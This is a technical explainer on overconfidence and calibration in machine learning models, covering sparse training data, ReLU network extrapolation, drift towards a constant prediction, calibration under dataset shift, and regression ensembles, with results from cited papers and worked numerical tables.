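|---|---|---|---|---|
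| 0 | 0.05 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 93% | 92% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 87% | 81% | 54% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 79% | 55% | 6% |

Widening the interval with the leverage formula solves only part of the problem. At x = 3 the interval becomes ±3.04σ, which restores 95% coverage if the true relationship is linear, but coverage is only 80% with the smaller curve and 20% with the larger one. The data would not reveal the curve either, because the estimated coefficient of an added x² term would have a standard error of about 0.75σ, which is larger than the true coefficient of either curve.

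Ignoring leverage does less harm within the range of the data. A model that averages the outcomes of k close neighbours has a leverage of 1/k, so ±1.96σ covers about 91% of new outcomes with three neighbours and 83% with one. These figures assume that σ is known. A flexible model has to estimate σ from the same few examples, which can make the coverage error far larger.

### How training deepens the error

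Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, or log loss. If a classifier gives an example's true class probability p, raising that class's logit lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.01 when p is 99%. The rate never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the logit long after the classifier gets the example right.

Only conflicting labels stop the predicted probability p of class A from rising towards 1. In a cell with 70 labels of class A and 30 of class B, the upward and downward pulls on A's logit balance at p = 0.7, because 70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7. In a cell with only three labels, all of class A, nothing pulls the logit down, so p climbs towards 1. When the true rate of class A is 0.7, the labels all agree in 37% of cells with three labels, 4% of those with nine and practically none of those with a hundred. A neural network has no separate cells, so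 examples elsewhere also restrain its logits through shared weights, but this restraint is weaker in more flexible networks.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyse the process in logistic regression, which computes a single logit as a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. They assume noisy labels and at least as many features as examples, so some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such weights doubles every logit and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training and the probabilities tend to 0 or 1. They prove that the calibration error then stays above a positive constant. If training stops at the right moment, the error instead tends to zero as the number of examples grows. But the stopping time in their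 proof depends on the true weights, so it isn't a usable rule.

The extreme case is an isolated training example. A flexible model can memorise its label, even if the label is a fluke, because the model has no neighbours with other labels to fit as well. In the first row of the table of cells, the classifier has one label and is 100% accurate on its training data but 58% accurate on new cases. With a hundred labels, it is about 70% accurate on both. This simple classifier's confidence always equals its training accuracy, so it is overconfident by the amount it overfits.

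Xiong and colleagues found that real networks also overfit far more on images with few close neighbours than on images with many. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because images with few neighbours may also have more ambiguous labels, and memorising those labels would cause overfitting however many neighbours the images had.

Something similar to memorisation happens in regression. If we add a 21st training point at x = 3 to the 20 points above, it pulls the line towards itself. The leverage at x = 3, now 0.58, measures how strongly. The distance from the added point to the line has variance σ²(1 − 0.58), or a standard deviation of 0.65σ. For a fresh outcome at x = 3, the distance has variance σ²(1 + 0.58), or a standard deviation of 1.26σ. An error estimate based on the fit at the isolated point would therefore be only about half the true value.

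This becomes a serious problem when a network predicts its own noise level. Such a network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance s²(x), and training minimises the sum over all examples of

½ [log s²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / s²(x)].

For a given residual y − μ(x), the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared residual. A network flexible enough to pass through every training point drives the residuals to zero. The predicted variances then shrink toward zero too, and the loss falls without limit. Because the network has fitted the noise, it predicts almost no noise. The 2019 paper *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* gives an example of a network that matches the true mean almost perfectly but still badly underestimates the variance.

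Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured the damage from collapsed variances on several kinds of data, using the negative log-likelihood on test cases, where lower is better. A network that predicted people's ages from photographs scored 27.4 after standard training. Multiplying all its variances by one constant, chosen on held-out examples, lowered the score to 3.4. On tabular data about songs, the same correction lowered the score only from 3.43 to 3.38. They suggest that training on the tabular data stopped before the network had fitted the noise, which would explain why its variances had not collapsed.

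Researchers disagree somewhat about how to prevent this overconfidence. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss has no finite minimum without regularisation, a penalty for complexity. Penalising only the mean or only the variance is not enough. Jordahn and colleagues doubt that one should penalise the mean, because very large networks often predict better after they have fitted every training point. They leave the mean unpenalised and fit the variance on held-out examples, where the residuals don't shrink to zero. For one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for this method to beat networks trained in the usual way. But a held-out set from the same source also has few examples in the sparse regions, so the variance there still depends largely on what the model learned elsewhere.

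### Logistic regression with the right model

A model can be overconfident without memorising anything. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for logistic regression under favourable conditions. The d features are independent and normally distributed, the labels follow a logistic model, and the number of examples n is much larger than d. In the limit where n and d grow together and d/n approaches a small constant, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level p between 0.5 and 1, by about C × d/n, where C is positive and depends on p.

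The proof compares the fitted weights ŵ with the true weights w\*. If θ is the angle between them and s is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability, then the true rate among cases with stated probability p is

average over Z of s( (‖w\*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × s⁻¹(p) + ‖w\*‖ × sin θ × Z ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term inside the brackets is the stated logit s⁻¹(p), made smaller if the fitted weights are too long or point in the wrong direction. The second term is the part of the true logit that comes from directions the fitted weights miss.

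In a rough calculation with 100 features, 1,000 examples and true weights of length 1, standard large-sample theory gives an error of about 0.07 in each direction at right angles to the true weights. Whether positive or negative, each error makes the fitted weights longer. Over 99 directions the errors combine to 0.07 × √99, or about 0.7, so the fitted weights have length √(1 + 0.7²) ≈ 1.22 and point 35° away from the true ones. A stated probability of 90% corresponds to a logit of 2.2, which the first term reduces to about 1.5. Averaging over Z then gives a true rate of about 80%. With 10,000 examples, the same calculation gives 89%.

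Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fitted models were overconfident in every case, and more so with fewer examples. They also fitted a logistic model to 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident both on the real labels and on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, where the model's form was known to be correct. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) corrects the overconfidence by adding random noise to the logits, with more noise when the angle between the fitted and true weights is larger.

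The result depends on the shape of the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Bai and colleagues constructed a different curve that produces underconfidence, although in their simulations this affected only probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. The theorem also covers only models without regularisation, which is a more important restriction.

Regression has a similar bias. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, study quantile regression, which learns an upper bound that a chosen share α of outcomes should stay below. They prove that even with a correct linear model, the bound covers only about α − (α − ½) × d/n of outcomes, where d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. With ten examples per feature, a 90% bound covers about 86%. The learned bound is too high for some inputs and too low for others,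 and the low errors lose more coverage than the high errors gain. With normal noise, raising a 90% bound by half a standard deviation increases its coverage to 96%, but lowering it by the same amount reduces it to 78%, for an average of 87%.

Flexible networks did much worse in the experiments. On data about crime in American communities, with 100 features and 1,599 training examples, a linear model's 90% bound covered 89% of new outcomes, while the bound from a wide three-layer network covered 63%. On bike rental data, with 18 features and 8,708 training examples, the same network's bound covered 88%.

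In these theorems, examples are scarce everywhere relative to the number of features, and the overconfidence does not depend on any input being unusually isolated. Leverage connects these results to sparse regions. In a linear regression with d coefficients and n training points, the average leverage of the training points is d/n. An isolated input has above-average leverage, so we can expect a larger error there.

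### When sparse data do not cause overconfidence

Strong regularisation can make a model underconfident instead of overconfident. In the cells with three labels, adding ten imaginary examples of each class instead of one lowers the average confidence to 0.54, while the accuracy stays at 0.61. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, also find that logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights is overconfident when the penalty is weak and underconfident when it is strong.

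How one chooses the penalty also affects overconfidence. Clarté and colleagues compared the penalty that gives the lowest log loss on validation data with the one that gives the fewest errors. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, but in most settings the one with the lowest log loss was much less overconfident, and with few examples per feature it was slightly underconfident. They also prove that Bayesian averaging is calibrated at every confidence level in their setting if it uses the correct prior and noise level. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Wu and colleagues show that, whenever training stops, the weight vector is within 45° of the one from a matching penalty and between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long.

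Sparse data also do less harm if the target is smooth. Suppose a cell has only three labels, but the true rate changes by less than a percentage point across a wider area with a hundred labels. A model that pools all hundred has nearly the same confidence and accuracy as if they were all in the cell. But it is hard to know how far to pool. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, analyse a nearest-neighbour method for functions that change by at most a fixed multiple of a power of the distance between inputs. The method averages many neighbours where training data are dense and only a few where they are sparse, because neighbours there are far away and their outcomes may differ. They prove that, under certain conditions, its error on the new population falls faster as the training set grows than it would with a fixed number of neighbours. Their theorems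 cover prediction error, not stated confidence, but one could also use a known limit on how fast the target changes to work out how wide an interval needs to be.

A model that assumes the correct form for a relation can predict well without nearby examples. With 2,000 points over [−1, 1] instead of 20, the leverage at x = 3 falls from 1.40 to 0.014. If the true relation is a line, the ±1.96σ interval then covers 95% of outcomes at x = 3, even though no training point lies beyond x = 1. But if the relation also has a quadratic term of 0.1σx², coverage there is 86%, and a standard significance test on the 2,000 points would usually fail to detect the term.

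## What classifiers do outside the training data

A fitted line keeps its slope beyond the last training point, whether or not the true relation does. The logits of many neural classifiers also follow straight lines far outside the data, and the softmax turns a large difference between logits into near certainty. On real images, however, a classifier's average confidence usually falls as they become less familiar. The classifier is overconfident on these images if its accuracy falls below its average confidence.

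### Why the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network, a common type of classifier, assigns a probability close to 1 to a single class when the input is far enough from the data in almost any direction. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer outputs its results, called logits, without this cut-off.

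For any input, some units are on (positive) and the rest are off. While this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so each logit is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant). The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of polytopes is finite.

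As α grows, the scaled input αx moves along a ray from the origin and eventually away from all the training data. Polytopes are convex, so a straight line between two points of a polytope never leaves it, and the ray can't return to a polytope it has left. Since there are only finitely many polytopes, the ray must end up in one and stay there.

In that last polytope, the logit of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α × (vₖ · x) + aₖ,

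where vₖ is the list of weights for class k in this polytope and aₖ is a constant. Each logit changes at the steady rate vₖ · x. If class m has the highest rate, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability,

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead of m over class l)), summed over the other classes l,

tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in the same polytope. If two did, the difference between their logits would stay constant, and the probability could remain split between them however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant, which can happen in a polytope where every unit of some layer is off. Even when the weights are distinct, the logits of two classes can tie for the fastest growth in some directions,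 but these are a negligible share of all directions.

Suppose there are two classes and the logit of one exceeds the logit of the other by 0.5 + 1.5α. The table gives the confidence with the ordinary softmax and after temperature scaling with T = 4.

| α | Lead | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 15.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 |
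| 20 | 30.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

Dividing the logits by 4 lowers the rate from 1.5 to 0.375, but the lead still grows without limit. With any fixed temperature, the model still becomes overconfident, only at a larger α. To keep confidence below a ceiling, the temperature would have to grow with α.

The theorem concerns confidence, not accuracy, so it does not by itself prove overconfidence. If a classifier is trained to predict whether a puddle is frozen from air temperatures between −5 and 5 °C, near-certainty at −40 °C would be justified. But a classifier trained on low doses of a drug, where recovery becomes more likely as the dose rises, would keep growing more confident of recovery at poisonous doses. The training data and the network's confidence look much the same in both cases.

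The softmax alone does not cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. A bump has height exp(−γr²) at distance r, where γ sets how quickly it fades. Far from every training point all the logits approach zero, and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. They prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

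r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the bump weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of 2.64.

### Confidence on house numbers and noise

Hein and colleagues also measured the confidence of ReLU networks on images unlike their training data. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on the CIFAR-10 test images, of which it classified 91% correctly. Its mean confidence was still 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, and 0.825 on noise. The training of these networks already included a penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

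A confidence threshold would not have filtered out most of the house numbers. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise images.

The noise images were either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, and both kinds were blurred and then restored to full contrast. In a separate experiment, Hein and colleagues took unblurred random pixels and looked for the smallest scaling factor α that raised the confidence to 99.9%.

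| Training images | Confidence on own test images | Confidence on noise | Median α for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

The scaled inputs are usually not valid images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. This is the main limit of the theorem, which needs inputs that can grow without bound. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled values to the permitted range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine in ten values to the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 network was typically almost certain about a mostly white picture with coloured specks. They also searched for small changes to the noise images that would raise the confidence,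 and these brought the mean to 1.000 for all four networks.

Measurements such as incomes or laboratory values often have no fixed maximum, so the theorem is closer to practice for them. But it does not give the distance at which confidence becomes high. The ray may cross many polytopes first, and confidence can fall along the way, for example where the ray crosses a boundary between two classes.

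### Uncertainty measures that stop responding

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that several common measures of uncertainty have a defect similar to that of the highest softmax probability when used to detect such inputs. They increase one feature without limit and keep the others fixed, as when a patient has one laboratory value far above the training range. If the logit of every class responds to this feature in the polytope where the input ends up, the class probabilities approach fixed values. If, in addition, no two logits respond at the same rate, the probability of one class again approaches 1.

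The result extends to methods that average several predictions. These may come from several networks or from one network with some units switched off at random, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Ulmer and Cinà show that four measures tend to fixed values as the feature grows:

- the highest softmax probability,
- the variance of the class probabilities across the predictions,
- the entropy of the averaged prediction,
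- the mutual information, which is the entropy-based measure of disagreement described earlier.

As a feature grows far beyond its usual size, an ensemble's averaged confidence can level off at a high or low value. Suppose that five networks each become certain of one class, and that four of them choose class A. The averaged confidence in A is then 80%, whether the feature is ten times its usual size or a thousand times. If all five choose A, the averaged confidence is 100% and the mutual information, which is meant to isolate model uncertainty, is zero.

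Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. A single network's confidence is high across large empty areas on either side of the crescents and low mainly along the boundary between the classes, including parts of the boundary far from any data. Its confidence depends much more on distance from the boundary than on distance from the training points. The theorem's condition failed at only about 6% of the plotted points. Some combinations of varied networks did better, and the theorem allows useful warnings at moderate distances, though not warnings that keep getting stronger with distance.

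Most current networks differ from the ones in these theorems. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their result extends to it. An extension seems plausible, since the two functions are nearly equal for large positive and negative inputs. Layer normalisation is probably a more important difference. It rescales the outputs of a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input, so a larger input need not produce larger logits. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves, using a theory of very wide networks, that one such layer keeps the output of a fully trained network bounded at any distance from the data. Bounded logits prevent the confidence from reaching 1, but it can still be high. With two classes whose logits can differ by at most 8, it can reach 99.97%.

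### Drift towards a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as photographs and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best constant prediction, which is the one that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each class in the training labels. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class a probability of 10%, so the classifier becomes less confident as its predictions drift towards it.

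To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. For images, its inputs were feature vectors from a separate network already trained on ImageNet. Their score is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct answer on the new inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier tells them apart with certainty.

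They measured the distance to the constant by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for equally common classes is the logarithm of the number of classes minus the entropy of the prediction. With ten classes, it is 2.3 when the prediction puts all its probability on one class and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. Across eight datasets, predictions were generally closer to the constant when the shift score was higher. The shifts included noise, drawings of familiar objects, skin images from patients in other countries and unfamiliar subtypes of known animals. Predictions also drifted towards the constant with other loss functions. Networks that predicted a mean and a variance gave larger variances on shifted inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

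A small example shows how the drift can arise. Suppose that a network reduces each image to two features, and that the lead of one class over another is 4 × (feature 1) + 0.1 × (feature 2). The first feature has a large weight because the training images differ mainly in that feature. A familiar image with features (1, 0.1) has a lead of 4.01 and a confidence of 98%. An unfamiliar image with features (0.2, 1) has a feature vector of almost the same length, but most of that length comes from the second feature, which has little weight, so its lead is 0.9 and its confidence is 71%.

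In a deep network, this loss can repeat at every layer. Kang and colleagues found that rotating digits or adding noise to photographs left less of each feature vector in the directions with large weights, and that the signal weakened in the later layers, leaving mostly the contribution of the biases. The output they calculated for a late feature vector of zero was close to the best constant prediction. They saw similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

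They support this explanation with a theorem about deep ReLU networks for two-class problems. Training pushes such networks towards weights that pass on features in essentially one direction per layer, so features outside that direction produce only small outputs. If the last layer has a bias, its learned value depends on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It matches the best constant prediction only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) adds some support, finding that bias terms drive networks towards the best constant prediction early in training, but it doesn't establish what the biases encode after training.

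Kang and colleagues report exceptions to the drift toward a constant prediction. They made adversarial images by changing the pixels of digits to increase the network's error. The predictions moved away from the constant and the features became larger, even though the images were easy to distinguish from ordinary digits. The same happened in a test of age prediction when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, to photographs of faces. Blurring the faces had produced the usual drift. The network predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, and they suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strengthen a feature the network relies on as well as weaken it.

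The evidence also has weaknesses. The shift score can be high even when the inputs are easy to classify. A set of only the red cars from the training distribution would be easy to distinguish from the full set, yet the network might classify it perfectly. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only the new reviews that the model misclassified. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence even without a shift, so that result is weaker evidence than the others.

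They also show how to use the drift. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. A network can learn to predict the reward for each option. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions drift towards these values will abstain more. This happened as the images became noisier, whereas an ordinary classifier that always named its likeliest class never abstained. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier that abstains below 80% confidence, the point at which the expected reward for answering is zero. But that rule depends on calibrated confidence, and the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues averaged 82.5% confidence on pure noise.

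### Larger inputs and unfamiliar patterns

The theorem and the drift are compatible because Hein and colleagues scale up an input without changing its pattern, while Kang and colleagues use inputs with unfamiliar patterns but a limited range of sizes. In the example with two features, the classifier's confidence on the unfamiliar image is 71%. Multiplying the image's features by 10 raises the top logit's lead from 0.9 to 9 and the confidence to 99.99%. An unfamiliar pattern can thus make the logits grow more slowly as the input is scaled up, but a large enough input will still produce near certainty unless the logits of the leading classes grow at exactly the same rate.

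*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes both behaviours, extending the last affine piece and reverting to an average of the training data, as substitutes for knowing the true relation. It argues that reverting to the average is in some respects more dangerous, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a value that is obviously out of range. This seems wrong for a classifier with balanced classes, since the constant prediction has low confidence. But if 99% of the training scans were healthy, the best constant prediction is a 99% probability that a scan is healthy, and a network that reverts to it will be very confident that an unfamiliar scan shows no disease.

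The drift can also be small. All four networks in the table above were less confident on noise than on their own test images, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But on house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell only from 94.9% to 80%, about a sixth of the way to the constant's 10%, while its accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

House numbers are an extreme case because the correct label isn't among the classifier's classes. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same and the classifier usually retains some accuracy, so one has to compare the drop in confidence with the drop in accuracy.

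### When accuracy falls faster than confidence

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for several methods on image, text and advertising data. They corrupted the images in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, at five intensities each. Both accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruption increased. The table shows the quartiles of the ECE, in percentage points, across the shifted versions of each dataset.

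| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Advertising clicks | Plain network | 4.1 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Advertising clicks | Temperature scaling | 5.5 | 11.3 | 14.9 |

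Temperature scaling helped on both sets of images, but a temperature chosen on clean images left a large error under the stronger corruptions. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues had simulated shift by replacing categories, such as the identifier of an advertisement, with random ones. Ensembles of ten networks were better calibrated than single networks on the heavily corrupted images.

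The networks in that benchmark are old. Current vision networks tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs and better calibrated under shift. But *Beyond Overconfidence* also shows that recalibrating an underconfident network can make its calibration under shift worse. Such a network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on all images, including corrupted ones where its accuracy has dropped. For EVA, a pretrained transformer, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest intensity of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest, compared with no recalibration.

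The better calibration under shift also disappeared when the networks were trained further on images from a different field, dermatology. On images of skin lesions, all the architectures, including the current ones, had a higher ECE when corruption increased their error rate. *Beyond Overconfidence* attributes the earlier robustness mainly to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. On this view, a foggy photograph is outside the ImageNet training set but still fairly close to other images the network has learned from, while a corrupted skin image is much further from them.

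In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, including new X-ray scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in other places. Some of these shifts also changed how common each class was, so they were not pure covariate shift. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated on the shifted data than those trained from scratch, and a check of model size indicated that pretraining was the reason. They still benefited from recalibration, especially when the calibration set included a few unrelated pictures of textures, though this often made calibration worse on familiar images.

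But pretraining on the right kind of image isn't always enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a feature vector. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. Lehmann and colleagues left the encoders unchanged, trained a linear classifier on the features, and added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four satellite and aerial datasets.

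On clean images, the encoders had a mean accuracy of 84% and a mean ECE under 4 points. Accuracy fell to 34% with medium cloud and 15% with the heaviest cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, ECE ranged from 32 to 82 points, and nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. An image entirely under thick cloud may contain no information about the right answer. A calibrated classifier would then predict something close to the class frequencies, but these classifiers moved towards them far too little, if at all.

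Encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident under shift than encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, although the two groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, medium cloud raised the expected calibration error (ECE) to 44 points for the satellite group and 25 points for the photograph group.

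Lehmann and colleagues found a possible explanation in the feature vectors. Corruption changed the arrangement of features less in the satellite encoders than in the other pretrained encoders. The satellite encoders' confidence also hardly depended on how far an image's features had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.07, compared with −0.17 for the other group. In 14% of cases in the satellite group and 6% in the other, an image's features moved more than the median but the model still gave a wrong answer with over 90% confidence. Pretraining may have rewarded features that resist disturbances, which would help under thin cloud but keep the logits high after the useful information is gone. The evidence is correlational and comes from a single training run, and retraining the encoders for each task might change the result. If the explanation is right, distances between these feature vectors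 may also understate how unusual a heavily clouded image is.

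## What regression models and ensembles do outside the training data

A classifier's confidence can't exceed 100%, but a regression model can predict any number, so its error outside the training data can grow without limit. Whether its predicted uncertainty also grows depends largely on how the model extrapolates.

### How each type of model continues a curve

Like the logits of the classifiers that Hein and colleagues analysed, the prediction of a ReLU regression network must eventually become linear along any ray. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the prediction of a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent quickly converges to a line outside the training range, and in its examples the curves straightened almost immediately. *Exactness at Inference* points out that eventual linearity limits the functions a network can represent, whereas the quick convergence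 concerns the function that training selects. Either way, a ReLU network can be right far outside the data only if the true relation is nearly linear there. If the relation is linear and the training data are varied enough, the network can learn to extrapolate it correctly.

Some networks use tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a tanh network's output tends to a constant along any ray. It adds that the corresponding proof for ReLU also holds for any activation function that approaches ReLU for large inputs, which would include GELU.

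*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that the predictions of networks with one input flatten exponentially fast. If the training data end at b, the prediction at a point x beyond b differs from its final constant by at most C × exp(−κ(x − b)). But C and κ depend on the learned weights, so the flattening can begin well outside the data. For example, a unit that computes tanh(5x) is within 0.01% of its limit at x = 1, while tanh(0.1x) is still nearly linear at x = 3.

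A regression tree splits the inputs at thresholds and predicts the average training outcome in each resulting region (leaf). The thresholds all lie within the training range, so an input beyond the last one stays in the same leaf no matter how far out it is. A random forest averages many trees, so its prediction also becomes constant and can't leave the range of the training outcomes.

Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, tested a tree on the relation y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ with a little noise. The training inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the outcomes lay roughly between 0 and 6. In the hardest test, the inputs lay between 1.3 and 2, so the true values ran from 7.8 to 12. A tree that predicts leaf averages would be off by at least about 1.8 on every one of them, which is 18 times the standard deviation of the noise. The tested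 tree's uncertainty estimate comes from randomly varying its splits, so it reflects only uncertainty about which leaf an input belongs to and stays bounded however far the input is from the training data.

The table shows idealised versions of the three behaviours. Each model has learned the curve y = x² from data between 0 and 1, and the tanh network happens to level off at 2.

| x | True value | ReLU network | Tanh network | Tree |
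|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

### What a learned variance does there

When a network predicts its own noise level, training compares the variance output with errors only at the training inputs, so outside the data this output also depends on how the architecture extrapolates. Suppose a ReLU network outputs the logarithm of the variance, and the standard deviation of the noise falls steadily from 0.2 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 1. If the network extrapolates the log variance linearly, it will predict a standard deviation of 0.05 at x = 2 and 0.025 at x = 3. If the noise had instead doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 over the same interval, the network would predict 0.8 at x = 3. Neither prediction reflects the lack of data at x = 3. A tanh network or a tree would eventually hold the variance constant.

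Even a correct noise variance would be smaller than the total predictive variance, because it leaves out the uncertainty about the curve, as in the earlier example of a line through twenty points.

In *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, Bahmani (2026) trained a model of artery walls to predict a lower and an upper limit for the stress in the tissue at a given strain (how far the tissue stretches). The data came from an established formula whose stiffness parameters varied at random between samples. Bahmani widened the intervals slightly using held-out samples, then tested them at strains beyond the largest one in training. The predictions followed the true stress well at first, helped by a built-in rule that each component of the response can't fall as its measure of strain rises. At very large strains, however, the intervals became narrower than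 the real variation between samples.

Bahmani gives two possible reasons: the intervals represent only noise uncertainty, and the form of the model may not match the tissue. The formula behind the data suggests how a mismatch could arise. It contains a term exp(k₂E²), where E measures the strain of the fibres and k₂ varies between samples, so the spread between samples grows faster than exponentially with E. A model trained only on moderate strains is unlikely to extrapolate its limits in that way. The adjustment from held-out samples can't correct for this, because it adds the same amount at every strain.

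### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

An ensemble offers a way to include uncertainty about the curve. In regression, the forecast is the average of the members' predictions, and the standard deviation of those predictions, their spread, serves as the measure of model uncertainty. If each model also predicts a noise variance, then, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, explain,

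total variance = average of the predicted noise variances + variance of the predicted means.

An ensemble's models should agree where data are plentiful, since they all fit the same data, but can differ where there are none. But the spread of their predictions measures disagreement, not error. Each model's prediction can be written as the sum of the truth, an error that all the models share, and a deviation of its own. The shared error moves every prediction by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread.

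Models in an ensemble usually have the same architecture and learn from the same data, so they tend to extrapolate in the same way. For example, three ReLU networks that fit y = x² between 0 and 1 might continue beyond x = 1 with slopes of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1.

| x | Average prediction | True value | Error | Spread | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 |
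| 3 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20 |

The spread grows with distance here, but the error grows faster. An ensemble of trees or tanh networks would do even worse, because each member's prediction levels off at a constant, so the spread stops growing.

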